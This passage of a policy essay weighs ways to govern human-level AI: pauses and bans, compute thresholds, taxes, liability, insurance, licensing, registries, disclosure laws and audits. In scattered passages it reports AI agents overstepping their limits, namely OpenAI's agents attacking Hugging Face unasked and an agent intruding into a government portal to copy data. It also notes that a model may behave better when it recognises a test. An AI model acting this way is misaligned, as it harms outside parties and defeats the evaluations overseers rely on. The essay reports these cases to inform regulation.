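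Taken literally, the rule against modification would stop a developer from fixing a dangerous flaw in a model that millions of people already use. The length of the pause would also depend on the government's hiring. A president who disliked the law could end the pause quickly by approving weak rules, and a dispute over appointments could prolong it for years.

Congress hasn't voted on the bill. Some employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, but it had little chance of passing a Republican Congress (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). Democrats won both chambers in November, and TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders will revive the bill in January. President Trump, who has ruled out even mandatory licences for new models,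 could still veto it, and overriding a veto requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Voters have been more willing to restrict data centres. Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* reports that American communities voted on roughly 45 local measures about data centres in November and passed about 33 restrictive ones. Voters were mainly concerned about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure, so these votes are weak evidence about support for banning human-level AI. A company that can't build in one county can also try to build in another.

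Some people want governments to be able to pause AI but are not yet asking for a pause. Willison (2026) reports that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. The signatories, who included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, explains that these tools would be for use if a slowdown ever became necessary. In September, state lawmakers who had led work on AI safety laws went further in a letter calling on the companies to agree on a framework for pacing immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

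Amodei also wants to slow down now. His September plan has three steps:

1. Independent evaluators work inside each frontier company and check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warns that some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

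Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". But he accepts narrower prohibitions. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that he would let authorities block the training of a model that didn't meet the safety standards for its capability level. He would also make companies wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. A law would have to define "much more capable", or companies could avoid the wait by dividing one large improvement into several small ones.

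The AI Futures Project's proposals work similarly. As Gan summarises them, they would set the risk ceiling and the minimum shares of compute for customers and safety, and limit which model a company may use for AI research. Cloud providers can distinguish training from answering customers' questions, but would find it much harder to tell whether a training run was meant to make a model safer or more capable. A company could therefore label some of its ordinary research as safety work.

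### Banning listed uses

The European Union's AI Act has banned eight uses of AI since February 2025, including scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment, inferring the emotions of workers or pupils, and building face-recognition databases from photos scraped off the internet. A company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

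Lawmakers have to define each banned use and its exceptions. The ban on reading workers' emotions, for example, has an exception for medical and safety reasons. An employer might claim that its cameras look for tiredness when it wants to know who is unhappy. A definition strict enough to prevent this could also ban a system that keeps exhausted drivers off the road.

A ban on specific uses of AI puts few limits on useful work, but it doesn't prevent anyone from building human-level AI. It also works best when a person has chosen the forbidden use. Nobody at OpenAI asked its agents to attack Hugging Face, so adding "attacking other companies" to the list of banned uses would have made little difference.

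### Whether anyone can police AI development

In 2010, McGinnis thought a person could do AI research in a garage. Some people still can, though not the training of a frontier model. The table uses assumed values for an H100 of 10^15 useful operations a second and 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling.

| Operations | Where the figure comes from | Time on one chip | Chips needed to finish in 100 days | Power |
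|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues' ban | 32 years | 120 | 0.16 megawatts |
| 10^25 | Sanders–Casar pause | 320 years | 1,200 | 1.6 megawatts |
| 5 × 10^26 | Epoch AI's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, from 2025 | 16,000 years | 58,000 | 81 megawatts |

Companies now build data centres that need hundreds of megawatts, have their own connections to the electricity grid and are visible to satellites. The chips also come from very few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes to use this to create a "Compute Pause Button", either by controlling who can obtain the chips or by building limits into the hardware.

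That makes a ban on frontier training much easier to enforce than McGinnis expected. But a cautious ban would apply to far smaller training runs, and 120 chips use less electricity than a large supermarket. Smugglers already move many more chips than that. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist (2025) estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024.

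A secret project could also spread its chips across many sites. Sixteen H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues would allow together outside a monitored site, would take about two years to reach 10^24 operations. In 2024, however, the start-up Prime Intellect trained its model INTELLECT-1 on up to 14 machines at once, each with eight H100s, across three continents. The training took about 6 × 10^22 operations, above the level at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring. An illegal run of 10^24 operations would need about 17 times as many, so it would be slow but possible.

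Training also takes less compute as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023 (plausible range 5 to 14 months). If that continued for five years, developers could use 10^24 operations to match a model that takes about 1.8 × 10^26 to train today (2^7.5 ≈ 180). The Sanders–Casar bill would have a secretary adjust the threshold every year. If compute needs kept halving every eight months, the secretary would have to cut the threshold by almost two thirds each time to keep the permitted capability constant.

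A ban might slow progress, because the largest companies do much of this research and need large experiments for it. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) also found, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, that much of the improvement appears only at large scale, so a small hidden project would gain less than the average suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, still doubt that a ban would hold AI back, because they think this would generally require lasting worldwide coordination, and perhaps control over many separate developers, while the cost of training kept falling.

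Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and nobody can recall the copies. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. A ban passed today could therefore stop the next large model, but fairly capable models would remain in circulation, and people could improve them with much less compute than the original training took.

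Britain tried to keep its industrial technology from spreading. An act of 1718 made it a crime to recruit skilled craftsmen for work abroad, and another of 1774 banned the export of tools for making cotton and linen. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had learned the trade in an English cotton mill, emigrated to the United States, having memorised the designs. By the end of 1790 he had a water-powered spinning mill running in Rhode Island. Francis Cabot Lowell, an American merchant, studied British power looms on a visit and had his own version built in Massachusetts a few years later. Parliament repealed the ban on emigration in 1824 and the ban on exporting machinery in 1843.

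AI algorithms can spread in the same way, and a thief can copy a model's weights more easily than Slater could rebuild a mill. Chips are harder to copy. American craftsmen could make Slater's machines from wood and iron, but nobody can rebuild TSMC's factories from memory. Britain also kept using the machines at home, so foreigners could see how profitable it would be to copy them. A ban that applied to everyone would leave less to copy. So the British failure is good evidence that governments can't contain knowledge for long, but weaker evidence that they can't control chips.

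A government could probably stop large training runs on its own territory for some years. The longer the ban lasted, the lower its threshold would have to be, and the more small computers inspectors would have to find. A country acting alone would gain little time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

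### What the company pauses of 2026 stopped

For several years Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards couldn't keep up with its models, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reports that Nathan Calvin, who had criticised Anthropic over a leaked draft bill, listed the change among decisions that made him question what the company stands for. Amodei answered with his own list, which included delaying the Mythos model.

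Both Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless stopped some of their work later that year:

- *OpenAI's training.* Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that the attack on Hugging Face had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published in September, gives the length of that pause as two weeks. The company also held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August.
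- *GPT-6.1 Astra.* In late September OpenAI shelved the release of this model, which it had planned for October. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns and that the company wanted to balance the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.
- *Anthropic's next model.* On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of training from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that it postponed the release of some advanced models and limited its own use of another. Amodei called the training delay a precaution, not a response to an incident.

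The pauses were short and partial. Anthropic continued its smaller research projects, and a company that shelves a release can still use the model internally. AI also advances a long way in six weeks. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as Faisal reports, it grows by about 30% in that time.

The voluntary pauses show that a company can stop a large training run without collapsing. They also show when a law could require permission, such as at the start of training or the first internal use of a new model. But they don't test whether a government could enforce a ban, because each company chose what to stop, could decide when to restart, and had no reason to hide anything. Anthropic's dropped promise is better evidence of what happens when safety threatens a company's competitive position, and it is a reason to prefer a law that binds all companies.

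### What a ban would cost

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and a ban could put other families in the same position.

The economic loss could also be very large. Erdil and Besiroglu consider an AI that can replace a worker and costs about $15,000 to build, a figure they derive from chip prices and a rough estimate of how much computing the brain does. In their simple model, an economy that saves at least 20% of its income would then grow by more than 30% a year, because it could keep adding AI workers. Ten years of 30% growth would make it nearly 14 times as large. They think widespread automation followed by growth this fast is about as likely as not by the end of the century, but they warn against placing much confidence in that estimate.

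Gan points out that even a slowdown hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the compute that a company could move to serving them once it had finished developing its strongest model. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would give up the American lead in AI, risk leaking sensitive information to inspectors and create some opportunities for authoritarian governments.

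Supporters of a ban reply that it would only postpone most of these benefits, while extinction would end them. In Jones's model, with γ = 2, waiting ten years for AI to raise growth from 2% to 10% reduces total welfare from 341.7 to 336.2, or by 1.6%. A ten-year ban that eliminated the risk of extinction would therefore be worthwhile if that risk was above 1.6%. If AI would also halve the death rate, the risk would have to be above 5.8%, because people would die during the delay who could otherwise have lived much longer.

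The median AI expert's estimate of the risk, 3%, lies between these two figures. At that level, the decision depends largely on whether narrower AI, which a ban could leave legal, would provide most of the medical benefits anyway. It also depends on how much safer AI would become during the ban. Without the longer lives, ten years of waiting would have to reduce the risk from 3% to below about 1.4% to be worthwhile.

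Amodei thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used them well, whereas Scher and colleagues think the work may take decades. Amodei also objects to a pause because authoritarian states might build AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, he and MIRI disagree mainly about whether countries can make and enforce such an agreement. If he wouldn't, he has to show that AI companies can build human-level AI safely, and Zvi says Amodei's essay doesn't explain why he believes they can.

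## Regulating AI: taxes, liability, licences and audits

A government can change how companies build and sell human-level AI without banning it. It can tax the risky part of the work, make developers pay for damage, require a licence before release, or require outside audits.

| Instrument | What officials have to know | What a developer has to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | How much harm a little more of some measurable activity does | Pay, or do less of it | The harm jumps suddenly, or nobody can measure the activity |
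| Liability | Who caused the damage and how large it was | Pay the victims afterwards | The damage exceeds what the developer owns |
| Licence | Whether a model is safe enough before anyone uses it | Wait for permission | No test can settle the question, or officials trust the company too much |
| Audit and disclosure | Whether the developer's reports are true | Publish safety plans, report incidents and admit inspectors | The developer sets its own standard or picks its own auditor |

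### When a tax works better than a cap

If officials know what an activity is worth and what harm it does, a tax and a cap have the same effect. A tax of 30 dollars a tonne stops the paper mills at 50 tonnes, and so does a cap of 50 tonnes. Weitzman showed in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) that the two differ when officials don't know how much the activity is worth to the companies.

Suppose AI companies want to test agents in a risky environment, and q is the number of tests they have already run. The next test is worth either 115 − q or 85 − q thousand dollars to them. The two cases are equally likely, and only the companies know which is true. The regulator's best guess is that they should run 60 tests, at which point one more would do $40,000 of harm. It can cap the tests at 60 or tax each one $40,000. With the tax, companies run 75 tests if the work is valuable (115 − 75 = 40) and 45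 if it isn't (85 − 45 = 40). With the cap, they run 60 either way.

| Harm from the next test, in thousands of dollars | Right number of tests | Loss with the cap | Loss with the tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises slowly: 10 + ½q | 70 or 50 | 75 | 18.75 |
| Rises quickly: 2q − 80 | 65 or 55 | 37.5 | 150 |

If the harm rises slowly and the tests are valuable, the cap stops the companies ten tests too early. The first missing test would have been worth $15,000 more than its harm and the last would have been worth nothing extra, so the loss is ½ × 10 × 15 = 75. The other losses come from the same kind of sum. In general,

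loss with the tax / loss with the cap = (slope of harm / slope of value)².

Each further test is worth 1 less than the one before. If the harm per test rises by ½ with each further test, the loss under the tax is therefore a quarter of the loss under the cap. If it rises by 2, the loss under the tax is four times the loss under the cap. Many economists prefer a tax for carbon because one more tonne does about the same harm whether a country has emitted a little or a lot that year.

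Some harm from AI may jump once activity passes a threshold, rather than rise steadily. Suppose each test uses one agent and does $40,000 of harm, but the company's monitors can follow only 70 agents. With any more, an attack gets through and costs outsiders another $5 million. Under the $40,000 tax, the company runs 75 tests if the work is valuable. There is an even chance that it is, so the expected loss from an attack is $2.5 million. Adding a cap of 70 tests prevents the attack and costs only $12,500 if the tests are valuable and nothing if they aren't.

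A tax of $45,000 per test would also limit companies to 70 tests, but only if the regulator is right about the most a test could be worth. If the next test is instead worth 130 − q thousand dollars, where q is the number of tests run so far, companies will pay the tax and run 85.

The case for a cap is weaker when nobody knows where the jump in harm is. If the attack is equally likely to come at any number of tests up to 500, each further test adds a 1-in-500 chance of losing $5 million, or an expected loss of $10,000. A tax works well when each test adds the same expected loss. So a government has most reason to impose a hard limit when it has some evidence of where the danger begins, such as a model's results on tests of hacking ability.

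### What a tax on AI could charge for

Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, give three reasons for a tax: to discourage harm, compensate the people harmed and fund regulators. Electricity is one of their clearest examples because utilities already meter it. The power company AEP Ohio told households to expect bills to rise by $27 in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities also build capacity for demand that may never come, and other customers can end up paying for it.

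Ohio now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years. A data centre that reserves 100 megawatts but uses 50 pays for 85. This encourages companies to forecast their demand honestly, whereas a tax on electricity use would encourage them to use less.

Taxing "AI" itself is harder. A search engine's servers may answer ordinary queries and also produce data for training a model, and an official would have to decide how much of that work to tax. Companies can also move their computing to places with lower taxes. Faivre and Cen also consider privacy loss and discrimination poor candidates for a tax, and few people would want a company to be able to buy permission to discriminate. Catastrophic risk is probably the worst candidate, because officials can't tell how dangerous an AI system is from the amount of compute it uses.

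In the United States, a tax on AI could pass the Senate with fewer votes than a licensing law. Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, while most other bills need 60 of the 100 Senate votes. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January 2027, enough to pass a tax but not a licensing law without Republican help. The president could still veto either.

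### Developers who think the risk is small

A government could instead charge a developer only when its product causes harm. This works badly if the developer is more optimistic than everyone else, a problem that Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

Imagine a model that would earn its developer $100 million. The regulator estimates a 2% chance that it will do $10 billion of damage. That is an expected loss of $200 million, so nobody should release it. The developer puts the chance at 0.2%. Even if it must pay for all the damage, it expects to pay $20 million and keep $80 million, so it releases the model.

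Officials could multiply the charge by ten, but they would have to know what the developer privately believes. They could instead demand $200 million in advance, whatever the developer believes, but that sum depends entirely on the regulator's 2% estimate, and the developer may know more about its own model.

Guerreiro and his co-authors find that neither regulatory approval nor compulsory testing is enough alone. If tests are cheap, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't pay for all the harm. This makes sense because a test gives the regulator and the developer the same evidence, and liability gives the developer a reason to guard against risks the test missed. The combination depends on reliable tests, though, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

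### Steering research towards safer designs

Taxes and liability also affect which kinds of AI are worked on by researchers. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two designs that compete for the same scientists. Either may prove harmful, and people learn this only by using it.

Gans finds that governments can also prepare for a harmful design by supporting more research on the leading one, because the research can make it worth keeping even if it proves harmful. Suppose each successful round of research adds 10 to a design's value, and a harmful design does 15 of damage. After one round, people should abandon the design if it proves harmful (10 − 15 = −5), but after two they should keep it (20 − 15 = 5). Governments often hear the opposite advice, to support the design that is behind so that people have an alternative. Gans himself recommended supporting several designs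 in his work on adoption.

That argument depends on the damage staying at 15 while the technology improves. If the damage doubled along with the value, the second round would leave people with 20 − 30 = −10. Misuse and loss of control both get worse as models become more capable, so what Gans calls "doubling down" looks risky for human-level AI. The argument is stronger for AI whose harm stays about the same as it improves.

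His comparison of policies is more useful. Banning an AI design, or research on it, also blocks work that might have made the design worth having, while a tax or liability leaves that work legal. In many of his cases, liability works better than a tax because companies start to take a possible harm into account before anyone has confirmed it. However, they do this only if they expect to be able to pay the damages.

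### Why a company that can't pay takes too little care

Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. Suppose a $100 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster from 0.2% to 0.1%. It saves society an expected $1 billion, so the company should take it. But a company worth $50 billion can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves its owners only an expected $50 million, and they turn it down. Steven Shavell analysed this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

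In this example, liability works once the company is worth more than $100 billion. The largest AI developers are worth several times that on paper, so the problem is smaller for them than for a start-up. The problem remains, though, because a developer's shares would be worth much less after its model had caused a disaster, and no court could collect anything after human extinction.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil proposes making AI developers pay before a catastrophe happens. He argues that courts should award punitive damages after a near miss, when an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for but could easily have caused more than the developer could pay for. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, and Weil would drop that requirement.

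If a type of failure happens 10,000 times for every time it costs $1 trillion, the developer should pay an extra $100 million in punitive damages for each near miss, or $1 billion if the ratio is 1,000 to one. A judge or jury would have very little evidence for choosing between these figures. The US Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. For a near miss that did $5 million of damage, that suggests a limit of about $45 million.

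The proposal could also discourage companies from looking for near misses. Anthropic found its three incidents by searching its own records, and a company that would be charged $100 million for each one it found might prefer not to search. A legislature could reduce this problem by charging much less for incidents that a company reports promptly and much more for those it hides.

### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear precedent

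Many countries make drivers buy insurance so that victims get paid. Under the same rule for AI developers, careless companies would also pay higher premiums. In the earlier example of a leaky test environment, an insurer would charge at least $5 million to cover a 1% chance of a $500 million loss. Sealing the environment costs only $2 million more, so the company would seal it, and no official would have to price the risk.

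However, insurers set prices from past claims, and there are none for an AI catastrophe. One widely used model could also harm thousands of insured businesses on the same day. The world's reinsurers (companies that insure insurers) had roughly $700 billion in capital in 2024, less than the cost of the $1 trillion disaster above. In late 2025 several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to leave AI out of ordinary business policies. If the law required more cover than anyone would sell, it would amount to a ban.

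Nuclear power had this difficulty in the 1950s. Private insurers would offer at most $60 million of cover per plant, and companies wouldn't build reactors that might bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped the total liability for an accident at $560 million, with the government paying most of it. Later amendments replaced the government's share, and the system now has two layers:

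1. Each large plant buys $500 million of private insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owner of every large reactor in the country pays up to about $166 million per reactor.

Together the layers provide about $16 billion. The nuclear industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress would decide what else to do for the victims. In 2024 Congress extended the arrangement to 2065.

The second layer gives every owner a reason to care how the others run their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, for which insurers paid about $71 million, nuclear companies founded an institute that inspects members' plants. Frontier AI developers could insure one another in the same way. They know more about each other's methods than most officials do. But there are only a handful of developers, compared with more than 90 American reactors, so each would have to contribute far more.

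The American cap on nuclear operators' liability is also a subsidy, because victims or taxpayers bear any cost above it. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at about $190 billion, nearly twelve times the American cap. Japan had set no cap, but the operator couldn't pay, so the government had to keep it in business. Unlimited liability for AI developers may therefore change less than it appears to, since they might also be unable to pay.

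### Finding someone to sue

Victims can hold a company liable only if they can identify it. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes that governments register AI agents, much as they register companies. Anyone who signed a contract with an agent could look up the person or business responsible for it. If the law also required people to check an agent's registration before dealing with it, the government could stop a misbehaving agent from doing business by cancelling its registration.

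A register of AI agents would work well for agents that order goods or hire people, since the other side can refuse to trade with an unregistered one. It would do little against an agent that breaks into a server, because an intruder wouldn't identify itself. Services Australia learned who had entered its portal only when OpenAI told the authorities, and a register wouldn't have changed that.

European law has recently made it easier for victims to claim compensation. The EU's new product liability rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026 and treat software, including AI, as a product. People who suffer injury, property damage or loss of data from a defective product don't have to prove that its maker was careless. But only individuals can claim, so the rules wouldn't help a company in Hugging Face's position. The European Commission also planned a separate directive on AI liability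 but withdrew it in 2025.

### Approval before release

Liability comes too late for harm that nobody can repair, which is the main reason to require a licence. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, look at how American law could accommodate one, with aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors as models. A full system would have roughly four steps:

1. Before training, the developer describes the planned model and how it will contain it, just as a power company needs a permit before it builds a reactor.
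2. During training, it tests the model at agreed stages and shows the regulator the results.
3. Before release, it submits a *safety case*, an argument with evidence that the model is safe enough for a stated use. Access through the company's own servers and publication of the weights need separate approval, because nobody can recall published weights.
4. After release, it reports problems, and the regulator can withdraw approval.

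Somebody has to decide what counts as safe enough, and general-purpose models have no accepted equivalent of the clinical trials that drug regulators can rely on. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways to write the requirement. A rule might specify the exact protocol for testing dangerous capabilities. Officials can enforce it easily, but it may soon be out of date, and companies may do only the minimum to comply. A principle might require only that models be safe and secure. It adapts to new models but leaves companies unsure what they must do and costs more to enforce.

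Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments start mostly with principles, supervise companies closely, hire experts quickly and add rules as people learn what works. This approach depends on officials being better at judging a company's safety work than at writing detailed instructions for it. That seems plausible, but officials would still need enough expertise to notice when a confident company is wrong.

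The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, partly because Boeing knew the aircraft best. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a flight-control system that the regulator hadn't properly understood pushed their noses down. Economists call it *regulatory capture* when a regulator comes to serve the industry it supervises. This can happen without bribes if the regulator depends on the company's knowledge.

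Licences can also protect large companies from new competitors, who can't afford the lawyers needed to get one. The usual remedy is to exempt small developers. This spares them the cost, but it also allows a small company to build something dangerous without a licence.

### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment protects free speech, which may include some of what AI developers do. Mark and Scher think the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case in which Daniel Bernstein challenged a requirement to get a licence before publishing his encryption program. Judges accepted that source code, which people can read, was a form of expression, but didn't extend this to the version that only a computer reads. The case ended without a ruling that binds other courts.

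A licence that someone needs before speaking is a *prior restraint*, which courts distrust but sometimes accept if the procedure is fair. When the Supreme Court struck down Maryland's film censorship system in 1965, it required a censor to decide quickly, go to court to block a film and carry the burden of proof. Mark and Scher expect that a well-designed licence for AI models would survive. But if courts applied the film standard strictly, officials would have to prove that a model was dangerous, whereas a precautionary licence puts the burden of proof on the developer.

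Classifying AI research as secret would be much harder to defend. The government would probably have to show that publication threatened direct, immediate and irreparable harm. It has long kept nuclear research secret under the Atomic Energy Act, but few AI papers pose a danger that a judge would call immediate.

The time needed to set up a licensing system may be the larger obstacle. Courts now expect Congress to authorise major new regulation clearly, so no agency could start such a system on its own. Once Congress had authorised it, the agency would have to propose rules, invite comments and answer them, which often takes more than a year. Congress could shorten this by writing faster procedures into the law. Congress should also specify when a company gains a legal right to develop or sell a model, since taking away such a right usually requires notice and a hearing.

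### Registries and private regulators

Hadfield suggests starting with registration, which requires less knowledge than licensing. In 2023, she, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed that developers register their most advanced models with the government. Developers would have to say how much compute and data they used, where the data came from, what tests they ran and what they knew about each model's abilities and risks. They wouldn't have to pass any test, and the information would stay confidential.

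Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before buying access, as employers check that a new worker may legally work. If a serious danger appeared, the government could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. Foreign developers would lose sales in the same way. But a suspension would affect only people who obey the law, and it wouldn't stop someone who had already downloaded an open-weight model from using it. Hadfield leaves open whether a business that runs such a model for its own use should have to check its registration.

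She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, also developed an answer to the shortage of expertise, called a *regulatory market*. The government sets the result it wants, for example that a model must not help amateurs build a biological weapon more than existing tools do. Private companies compete to design the tests and controls that achieve it. Each AI developer must hire one of these private regulators and follow its requirements. The government licenses the regulators and closes down those that fail to achieve the result.

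One risk is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit-rating agencies, paid by the banks whose products they rated, gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that collapsed in 2008. Hadfield replies that a private regulator loses its whole business if the government takes away its licence, and that the threat is credible because competitors could take over its clients. Industry can also capture politicians and public officials through campaign donations and the prospect of jobs. She concludes that capture is probably no more likely in her system than under direct government regulation, and may be less likely.

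That reply is convincing where the government can see results. For example, it could count the accidents of self-driving cars and punish a regulator whose clients had too many. But where disasters are rare, a lenient regulator could look as successful as a strict one for years, while charging its clients less and demanding less of them. The government would then need to judge the regulators' tests, which requires the expertise it was trying to do without.

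### The disclosure laws

The laws already passed mostly avoid these questions. They make developers publish what they do about safety and report what goes wrong:

- *California's SB 53* has applied since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that it requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.
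- *New York's RAISE Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, developers must report an incident within 72 hours, and within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. Companies with over $500 million in annual revenue must also register and publish a safety framework. The state can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
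- *Illinois's SB 315* starts at the beginning of 2027 with similar requirements, and adds independent audits.
- *The EU's AI Act* has required the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft since August 2025. It presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations belong in this group. The European Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The National Law Review reported in July that the EU had postponed separate duties for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

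New York's law, like California's, also covers companies' internal use of their own models. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that large developers must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from such use. This kind of use led to the attack on Hugging Face. The state opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a new centre at Binghamton University will help to review the companies' frameworks. A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

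The American fines are small relative to the companies' revenue. Reuters reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. At that rate, the company earns $3 million, New York's largest fine for a repeated violation, in about 24 minutes. If skipping a safety step brought a release forward by one day and raised that day's sales by 2%, the gain would exceed that fine. The EU's 3% fine equals about eleven days of revenue for a company of any size.

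New York's original bill, which passed the legislature in June 2025, allowed fines of $10 million and $30 million. The governor's amendments cut these to $1 million and $3 million. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the amended law also defines large developers by revenue instead of compute, which narrows the group. Whether these changes were regulatory capture or a sensible step towards a common standard is partly a matter of opinion, since companies do save effort when states have the same rules.

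The definition of an incident matters as much as the fine. Under California's law, a critical safety incident generally has to involve death, injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that copies unpublished health statistics from a government portal may meet none of these conditions. A company could then obey the law without telling the state about the kind of intrusion that was most common in 2026.

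Companies also write their own safety frameworks, and New York can fine large developers that break theirs. This is stricter than relying on good intentions, but a developer can lower its risk of a fine by promising less. The state can discourage this by reviewing the frameworks publicly, and customers may avoid a company whose framework is obviously vaguer than its competitors'.

### Who pays the auditor

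An outside audit should make it harder to publish a good plan and ignore it. The best evidence on how to arrange such audits comes from a study of industrial pollution in India. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied factories in Gujarat that had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. The auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for smoke particles, but the true share was 59%.

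The researchers then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. The auditors no longer depended on the factory for work, because officials assigned them at random and a central fund paid them a fixed fee. Other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories cut their pollution.

Auditing AI is harder than measuring smoke, and no one can recheck the results in an afternoon, but AI auditors face the same temptations. A law that requires independent audits will be much more effective if the developer doesn't choose or pay the auditor directly, and if someone checks a sample of the auditor's work. Auditors also need access. Hadfield points out that outsiders who can only send questions to a model can't tell what filters the company has added or whether it changes the model afterwards. OpenAI let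 METR's investigators work on its premises after the July attack but kept the right to redact their report.

The federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force. Nobody can fine a company for ignoring it, whereas New York can fine a large developer for ignoring the framework that developer has published. Companies may also drop such promises under competition, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause.

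### Whether federal law will override the states

Technology companies would prefer one national law. Matt Schruers, who leads the trade group CCIA, argued at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). For example, some laws make companies verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they may keep to do it.

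An economist at CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, and that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions. The estimate is of little use for judging the disclosure laws, which apply to a few very large developers and probably don't slow AI adoption much.

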